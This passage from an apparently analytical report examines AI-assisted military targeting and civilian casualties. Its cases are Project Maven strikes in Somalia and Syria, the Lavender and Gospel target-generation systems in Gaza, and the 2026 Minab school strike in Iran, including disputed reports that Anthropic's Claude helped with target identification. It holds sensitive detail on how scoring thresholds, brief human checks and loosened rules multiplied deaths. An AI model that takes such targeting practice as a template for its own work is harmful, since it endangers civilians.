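A weak report may be true, but it may also describe another country's strike. Horn Diplomat reported that a UN analysis covered 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, with 57 civilian casualties, and described only 14 of the strikes as "US supported". Any strikes that Airwars wrongly attributed to the United States would make the real increase larger than the table suggests if they fell in the earlier period, and smaller if they fell in the later one.

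New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) warns that Airwars' broad criteria make periods hard to compare. Its main example is 2023, when most of the strikes Airwars listed had not been acknowledged by the United States. The problem was probably smaller before 2020, when most strikes were acknowledged.

The growth in strikes is more certain. CounterVortex's *US air-strikes target Shabaab ‘encampment’* (2018) gives 31 strikes on al-Shabaab in 2017. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* gives 14 American air strikes in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Together, these figures show 45 strikes in 2016 and 2017 and 110 in 2018 and 2019, also 2.4 times as many.

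Estimates of civilian deaths, by contrast, differ more between the groups recording them than between periods. For 2018, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline lists two to eight civilians killed in 45 strikes, or 0.04 to 0.18 per strike. Even the higher rate is less than half of Airwars' rate for the years before Maven.

Africa Command's own count was lower still. In early 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian deaths from all its operations in Somalia, The Intercept reported. The two were a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. The command first said the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this a year later. It had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses.

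### Looser rules and Palantir's reply

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Officers there no longer had to meet the near-certainty rule, which had probably saved lives in Pakistan, or judge that a target threatened the United States. They could kill anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, after less coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*.

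Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically". The command carried out strikes that it would previously have rejected. Bolduc also said that any man of military age was a legitimate target if observers saw him with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area that the United States considered supportive of the group. Software that detects people becomes more dangerous under this kind of standard, because people exercise less judgment between detecting someone and treating him as a target.

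Shabibi also notes that the Trump administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. Either change could have increased the number of strikes or the share of mistakes, even if the software had no effect.

The timing also suggests that the rules explain the number of strikes better than Maven does. Strikes more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, almost entirely before Maven could have had an effect. If nearly all of the 31 strikes in 2017 came after the rules changed in March, the annual rate was already about 40 when the software arrived, compared with 47 in 2018. The further rise to 63 in 2019 could reflect Maven's goal of finding more targets faster, or a command growing used to its new freedom.

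Airwars' two-year baseline mixes about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the looser new ones. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, so that the looser rules applied throughout. But with perhaps 30 strikes in those months, the test would detect only a very large effect.

In reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, a spokesperson for Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, described Maven's technology as critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The spokesperson said the American military was now better prepared to win "in a responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". The reply included no casualty figures. Palantir was not responsible for the software that reached Somalia in 2017. It began working with Maven's leaders on a platform for displaying detections in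 2018, according to Kraus, and an army corps started testing that platform for targeting in 2020.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike in Syria is clearer evidence of what the software contributed than the Somali totals are. On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American cameras were pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

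Helicopters hit the vehicle and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

The program correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the commander misjudged what the vehicle was doing there, which the software could not determine. Without the detection there would probably have been no attack, because nobody else had seen the vehicle. If it had been carrying gunmen to the compound, detecting it might have saved American lives.

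Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team argued that the ten civilians who died in Kabul in 2021 would still be alive if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That is possible, since the strike team missed a child on its video. But a detection would have helped only if someone had responded by stopping the strike, and the commander at Barisha treated a detection as a reason to fire.

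### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi and the missing records

Barisha is unusual because a journalist found out, years later, that the software had played a part. Normally nobody outside the military can tell whether it did, and in at least one case the military could not tell either.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter.

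This could have been the first death that any military had acknowledged from an AI-assisted strike. But when reporters asked about it for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the command's spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found no indication that AI played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the investigation could hardly have supported the first.

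The investigation probably never looked into the question. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. An assessment may therefore record that a strike killed someone but not whether software had suggested the target.

That gap would defeat even a perfect count of the dead. Let s be the share of strikes that used the software, h₁ the deaths per assisted strike and h₂ the deaths per unassisted strike. The overall rate is then

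h = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

For Somalia after 2017, Airwars' figures give only the overall rate, h, which is 0.52 civilian deaths per strike. Suppose the software assisted one strike in five. If unassisted strikes stayed at the old rate of 0.39, assisted ones killed about 1.0 civilians each, more than twice as many. But if the looser rules had pushed the unassisted rate up to 0.6, assisted strikes killed only 0.18 each, less than a third as many. Both cases are consistent with the recorded 153 strikes and 79 deaths. Shabibi accepts this limit and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role without knowing which strikes used it.

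A small effect would be undetectable in any case. If the software had assisted one strike in ten and halved the deaths in those strikes, it would have saved about three or four people over two years, a number far smaller than the uncertainty in the death count.

Keeping the necessary records would not be difficult. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. If the military copied that label into a target's strike file and any later assessment of civilian harm, analysts could compare AI-assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules. They would also need to know what the software had done, because finding a new target increases the number of people at risk and warning of a bystander reduces it.

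Public information about Somalia has become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By the end of November 2026, Africa Command had carried out at least 104 strikes that year, almost twice the annual average for 2018 and 2019.

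## Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

In Somalia, nobody outside the American military could tell which strikes had relied on software. Journalists have learned more about the targeting software used in Gaza, because Israeli officers who used it have described it. The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of the century. Two targeting support systems, the Gospel and Lavender, helped its officers find places and people to bomb.

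### How the Gospel and Lavender worked

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is software that recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and a smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. In *A mass assassination factory*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine in November 2023, seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services described how the army used it. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that the software cross-references phone conversations, satellite pictures and mobile phone signals.

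Lavender recommends people as targets. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham (2024), for *Lavender*, that engineers gave the software data on known militants and that it learned which characteristics those people shared. They said it then gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score in such a system, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

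Civilians can have the same characteristics. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A source who worked with the team that trained it said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. Including them would have raised the scores of other civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

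The length of the list depended on the score at which a person became a target. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones. The army was therefore using new targeting software with a type of bomb that guided munitions had been replacing since 1991.

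B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would catch the error if a militant had given a phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

### Official statements and anonymous officers

The Israeli military announced in November 2023 that it was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly, with "minimal damage to non-combatants". There is also good evidence that it had software for scoring people. Abraham obtained video and slides of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The lecturer explained that a system ranked people by their similarity to known militants and that officers then chose the threshold. The lecturer also said the army had first used the system in 2021 and stressed that people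 made the final decisions.

The 37,000 names, the 20-second check and the error rate come from officers whom Abraham does not name. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) also described the systems, but its sources included media reports and interviews with journalists, so its report is only partly independent confirmation.

The military denies that it had a kill list or used AI to decide who was a militant. It calls the software an auxiliary tool and says that an analyst must examine each target independently.

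Kingsley's reporting supports parts of both accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which sounds less sophisticated than the scoring system Abraham described. Three officers said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. In other units, officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. The very brief check was most likely normal in some units and unacceptable in others.

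### What a 10% error rate means

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army approved the list for general use.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The 10% figure comes from a sample, and if the staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

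The 10% is a share of the people on the list, not of Gaza's population. If Lavender had wrongly flagged 10% of all civilians, it would have listed more than 220,000 innocent people. Wrongly flagging 3,700 would mean an error for about one civilian in 600. The software is fairly selective by that measure, but even a small error rate produces many mistakes when it scores an entire population.

There are two reasons to think the error rate was sometimes higher. The check reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and a police force, so it may have passed people who were not fighters. The rate also depends on the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and a looser one gives 37,000, of which 10% are wrong. (The figures for the strict threshold are invented.) The number of mistakes rises from 1,000 to 3,700, so about 16% of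 the 17,000 added names are wrong. A check made at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the error rate among people whom officers add by lowering it.

Listing targets faster can also increase harm even if accuracy stays the same. An office that finds 50 targets a year and gets 10% of them wrong makes five mistakes a year. If software lets it find 100 targets a day at the same error rate, it makes ten mistakes a day. One officer would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to check all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, the checks would take 18 officers a full year. An army that wants to use the whole list quickly therefore has a strong reason to keep checks short. Officers who see the software get most cases right may also start to trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias, which experiments can measure more directly.

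An error rate of 10% may be no worse than human performance. Khan and Gopal's survey in Iraq suggested that roughly one air strike in ten in built-up areas was a deadly misidentification, although their figure is for completed strikes and Lavender's is for names on a list. One of Abraham's sources defended the approach, saying there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant.

Mistaken identity may also have caused only a small part of the harm. Suppose that five civilians live with each man on the list and that every bomb kills everyone at home. A correct strike kills five civilians and a mistaken one kills six, because the target is a civilian too. With a 10% error rate, the average is

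0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1 civilian deaths per strike

An error-free list of the same length would reduce the average only to 5.0. Removing the wrong names without replacing them would cut total deaths by about 12%. If the army kept the flawed list but attacked each man when he was alone, the average would drop to 0.1. The household size is invented, but for any family of ordinary size, the decision to bomb men at home affects the death toll far more than the errors on the list.

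Legality depends on more than the error rate. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that concluded that Lavender violates humanitarian law. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the strongest legal objection is to how the army used the list. Some units listened to a suspect's calls before confirming him as a target, so this precaution was probably feasible for the others too.

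### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. Its AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day once it began operating in the May 2021 war. At that rate, the centre would have produced 1,100 targets during the 11-day war, as many as the army would have created in 22 years at the earlier rate.

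Kochavi's comparison probably exaggerates the change. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to prepare at 50 a year. The figure of 50 a year must describe quiet periods or a particular kind of target. The number of targets struck is a better measure, and +972 Magazine reports it for five campaigns.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
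|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| May 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First 35 days from 7 October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times as high as in the earlier campaigns and, even more unusually, was sustained. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks or less. By mid-December 2023 it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

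Software is only part of the reason. In the May 2021 war, a machine produced 100 targets a day, yet the air force struck targets no faster than in 2008 or 2012. In 2023 the army also attacked kinds of target it had mostly left alone before. Of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days, it classed 1,329 as "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. Sources who had worked on such targets said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that aircraft had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

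### Counting the dead in Gaza

Figures for deaths in Gaza usually come from its health ministry, which is part of the Hamas government. The Palestinian news agency WAFA put the toll at 74,812 as of 5 December 2026 (*Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*, 2026). The ministry's count does not separate civilians from fighters. It also leaves out bodies still under rubble and people who died of hunger or illness because of the war, according to the German broadcaster DW. Israel long disputed the figures, but its army now broadly accepts them, according to Israeli media reports cited by DW.

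Airwars checked the ministry's early records against nearly 3,000 names of civilians killed in the first 17 days, which it collected mostly from posts by relatives and friends. It found 75% of the names on the ministry's first list of the dead. So many matches would be very unlikely if the ministry had invented its list.

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023, in which 5,139 to 6,668 civilians were killed. The minimum is three and a half times the figure for March 2017 in Iraq, the deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded. At least 88% of the civilians died alongside a relative, and 92% of the children died in incidents that destroyed a residential building. These findings are consistent with the officers' accounts of a campaign against family homes.

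Airwars's figures only partly support its description of Gaza as also the worst case by deaths per incident. Gaza had 195 incidents that killed at least ten civilians, with an average of 20 deaths each, while Iraq in March 2017 had 46, with an average of 29. Incidents that killed children killed more than five children on average in Gaza, compared with about three in Raqqa. But the difference in total deaths came mainly from the number of deadly incidents.

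The study cannot measure harm per strike, because Airwars leaves out strikes that harmed no civilians. It also counts a person as a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. It found public evidence of a dead militant in only 26 of the 606 incidents. The real number was probably higher, since families and armed groups may not disclose that a dead person was a member.

Israeli officials defend the campaign by citing the ratio of civilians to fighters killed. In December 2023, when the death toll was about 16,000, the army's spokesman Jonathan Conricus called a ratio of two civilians per militant "tremendously positive". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in May 2024 that the ratio was closer to one to one. They argue that these ratios are similar to or better than those of comparable wars, and that Hamas is responsible for many of the civilian deaths because it fights from homes,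 hospitals and tunnels beneath them. Officers who criticised the bombing also told Abraham that Hamas deliberately operated among civilians, but said the army chose to bomb many suspects in homes from which nobody was fighting.

Israeli intelligence records contradict the official ratios. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, used May 2025 figures from a classified database. The database listed 47,653 members of the two armed groups. The army believed it had certainly killed 7,330 of them and probably killed another 1,570. The health ministry's toll was then about 53,000. If the other 44,100 were civilians, they made up 83% of the dead, or about five for every militant.

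The database misses some fighters, including people who joined the fighting without belonging to either group and members whom the army killed but could not identify. A ratio of two civilians to one fighter would mean that it missed about as many fighters as it recorded. A ratio of one to one would mean that the army killed 26,500 fighters, more than the highest Israeli estimates in the article. One source attributed an earlier army figure of 17,000 to commanders who reported their own kills without listing names. However, the total of 53,000 deaths was probably too low, and correcting it would raise the civilian share.

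The army did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without giving its own. The database is still the best available evidence, because the army had to attach intelligence to each death it considered certain. A ratio for the whole war does not show whether any particular attack was lawful, but it makes the official claims of restraint hard to believe.

The number of deaths also grew faster than the number of targets. By 11 November 2023 Israel had killed 11,078 Palestinians, or 0.74 for each of the 15,000 targets it had struck. For 2014, +972 Magazine describes 606 deaths as about a quarter of the civilian toll, which implies about 2,400 deaths. That is close to other counts of all the Palestinians killed in that war, and gives about 0.4 to 0.5 deaths per target. Deaths per target therefore rose by roughly 60% to 90%, while the number of targets more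 than doubled. The comparison is rough, because both wars included ground fighting and one target can be a tunnel entrance or a tower block. But it does not support the claim that the Gospel minimized harm to civilians.

### The software and the loosened rules

Kingsley and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. They found that within hours of the Hamas attack, at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command began allowing mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

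| Target | Civilians at risk per strike before the war | From 7 October 2023 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant | often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | up to 20 | special permission needed above 10, from 5 November |
| Senior commander | dozens | more than 100 on a few occasions | still exempt from the tighter limits in 2024 |

Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for strikes on junior militants, though B. said it fell to five for a time. One source said the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths in a strike on a brigade commander. In the American campaign against Islamic State, by contrast, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

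The limits are maximums, not averages. If the strikes on each of the first 15,000 targets had killed 20 civilians, 300,000 civilians would have died. A fixed limit also cannot replace a proportionality judgment about each target. The army says it assessed every target individually.

The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, shows how much the rules could matter. In 2014 the army attacked his home after phoning the neighbours twice and dropping a small projectile on the roof as a warning. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In October 2023 the army attacked him at his siblings' home without warning, and a guided one-ton bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. Because the army had already targeted him in 2014, it probably needed no new software to identify him.

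The timing also suggests that Lavender did not cause the early surge in deaths. The army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. By then the dead already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, which would mean it was ending as the approval came. This conflicts with the accounts of other sources, who described the list growing for weeks afterwards.

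The software probably mattered more once the army had used up its older targets. Before the war, officers had carefully researched a "target bank" of hundreds of militants and sites. Eleven officers and officials told The New York Times that the air force struck much of it within days. Commanders then pressed intelligence units for more targets, and five officers said many units were encouraged to propose a set number each day. Without the software, the army might have run short of targets, as it had in earlier wars.

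The Israeli military might also have bombed Gaza without the software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software gave mass bombing "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". The article reports a cabinet exchange two days into the war, which Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) also recounts, in Turkish. Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief, said that aircraft had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bomb with everything he had. If the cabinet would have accepted bombing without target lists, the software could have had little effect on the death toll, or could even have directed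 some bombs away from people with no link to Hamas.

B. made a version of the humanitarian case for automation, arguing that statistical software was more trustworthy than a soldier whose friend had just been killed. That is reasonable for scoring potential targets, but grieving and angry people still chose the scoring threshold, the number of civilian deaths they would accept and when to attack. Several officers described a mood of revenge, which the software could not counteract.

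A second kind of software, used to estimate collateral damage, probably caused deaths more directly. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to judge what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate. If 80% of a sector's residents had gone, the officers would count a house that normally held ten people as holding two. But families who stay behind in a war tend to gather in one place. In November 2023 a strike in Gaza City, which the army said was aimed at a tunnel, hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. By then 52 people were sheltering there, though this method would have produced an estimate of only a handful, and at least 42 died.

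American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this method, and Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone checks. The army rarely counted civilian deaths after a strike, so it had little chance of learning how inaccurate its estimates were. Abraham's sources said that for junior militants, the army did not even check whether the target had died.

The loosened rules explain more of the toll than the software does. They allowed the army to kill a low-ranking fighter at home with his family, and no improvement in the lists could have offset that. The software made the rules far more deadly by supplying names and addresses in large numbers. Permission to attack any member of Hamas would have had much less effect if the army could have located only a few hundred of them.

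When Israel later tightened its rules, bombing fell faster than deaths. The army used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. The death toll rose from about 16,000 in December to 35,000 in May, or some 3,800 a month, roughly half the earlier pace. Ground troops caused some of those deaths, so the figures cannot show whether each air strike became safer.

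Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for bombing at home, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were already damaged or destroyed. Yet The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports that the conflict monitor ACLED found an even higher civilian share of deaths between March and September 2025 than the leaked database implies for the war up to May. Unless the army had resumed the practice, something other than Lavender's lists was keeping the civilian share high.

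## The Minab school strike and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Critics quickly blamed AI for the school strike because the American military had planned its strikes with AI-enabled software, but later evidence points to an older human mistake, which the software did not catch.

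### How the military used Maven

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the Pentagon's 2017 computer vision project, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military used it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The software can suggest targets, rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack, but people still decide what to strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

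Maven also used Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts conflict on what Claude did. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

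A source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. The source had an obvious interest in denying it. But The Decoder's figure of 1,000 is also roughly the number of targets struck that day, so The Decoder may have confused targets that Claude suggested with targets that Maven helped to process. No account gives evidence that Claude proposed the school.

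The table compares the pace with two earlier campaigns.

| Campaign | Period | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | August 2014 to early 2019 | about 81,000 | about 50 |
| Gaza | first 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |
| Iran (American forces) | first month | 13,000 | about 430 |

Airwars found that the attackers hit more sites in the first days of the Iran campaign than in the first days of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. The Associated Press reported this analysis in its investigation of the school bombing, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

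The American military could bomb on the scale of the Iran campaign before it had AI. It used 29,199 munitions in Iraq in about a month in 2003, roughly three for every two aim points, which implies about 19,500 aim points. One target can have several aim points, so the Iraq and Iran campaigns may have been similar in size. In both wars, planners had prepared many of the targets long in advance. Maven probably made the opening of the Iran campaign faster and reduced the staff it needed, but the totals don't show that Maven made the campaign possible.

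By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. The war was still going on in late November, which matters because the humanitarian claim is that machines can achieve the same military result with fewer civilian deaths.

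### Civilian deaths across the campaign

In a July letter to the American government, published by OHCHR (2026), six UN human rights experts cited reports that at least 3,375 civilians died in the whole campaign between 28 February and 6 April. Of these, 496 (15%) were women. Bombs that hit homes tend to kill men and women in more equal numbers, so the total may include many soldiers, although civilian men may also have been more exposed than women.

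The figure also combines deaths from American and Israeli attacks. Hudson, in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500. If American strikes had killed all 3,375 people, the rate would be 0.25 civilian deaths per strike. If they had killed only the 157 people whom Airwars identified at Minab, it would be about 0.01. Airwars' estimates for the campaign against Islamic State imply 0.10 to 0.16 deaths per target, within that range. So the figures cannot show whether American strikes killed more or fewer civilians per target than they did in that campaign.

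Total harm is easier to judge. If the UN experts' figure is roughly right, in 38 days the two countries killed between a quarter and two fifths as many civilians as the coalition against Islamic State probably killed in almost five years.

Hudson also writes that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes in Iran, so there may be too few unassisted strikes to compare with the assisted ones. In Somalia, the obstacle was that outsiders did not know which strikes had used the software.

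The school strike shows how much one mistake can affect average harm per strike. If the school was the only misidentification among the first day's 1,000 targets, the share of mistaken strikes, m, was 0.1%, far below the one in ten that the survey of bombed sites in Iraq suggested. But the 157 deaths there alone added about 0.16 deaths per strike to that day's average. An error rate is therefore a poor measure of civilian harm unless it is combined with the number of people each error could kill.

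### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the rest of the base in a single compound. Workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

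In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the building had become a school and recorded the change in a digital tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not linked to the military's main target database, MIDB. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

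The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, after the play area and football pitch had appeared. Newer images would have helped, but the old ones should have raised doubts if somebody had examined them closely.

A fixed site such as the Minab compound is a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance. Albergotti's sources thought it had probably come from a list that the military had compiled over decades, subject to review by its lawyers. In the last day or two before an attack, reviewers would normally look at each target again. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. The software could have detected the new walls, but under this procedure a person had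 to become suspicious before it was used.

There was also an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* quotes people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, who said the command used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

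28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his 10-year-old son about ten minutes before hearing the explosions.

The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), which describes the findings of a UN fact-finding mission. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to a chosen point. Two hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the ground floor, and the second hit children who had gone upstairs after the first strike. Other munitions hit the base next door. The Associated Press could not confirm how many had struck the school itself.

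The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". Other accounts describe the Guard base as the target. Both accounts can be true if the planners believed that the building still belonged to the base. The missiles hit where the planners aimed them, so more accurate missiles would not have spared the school.

### Death tolls

Airwars spent months checking public sources and identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's count, and *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN mission's.

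| Source | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157–168 | at least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | more than 150 | about 120 |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports it | 168 | – |
| UN human rights experts' letter | at least 168 | – |

Some accounts give a higher toll, including The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total for everyone, so The New Arab may have counted the teachers twice. Airwars' figure is the most reliable because it is based on victims' names. Iran's government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, but the independent count is close to the government's.

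### Competing accounts of the cause

Journalists agree that the target database was wrong. They disagree about why nobody noticed before the attack, and about how much the software contributed.

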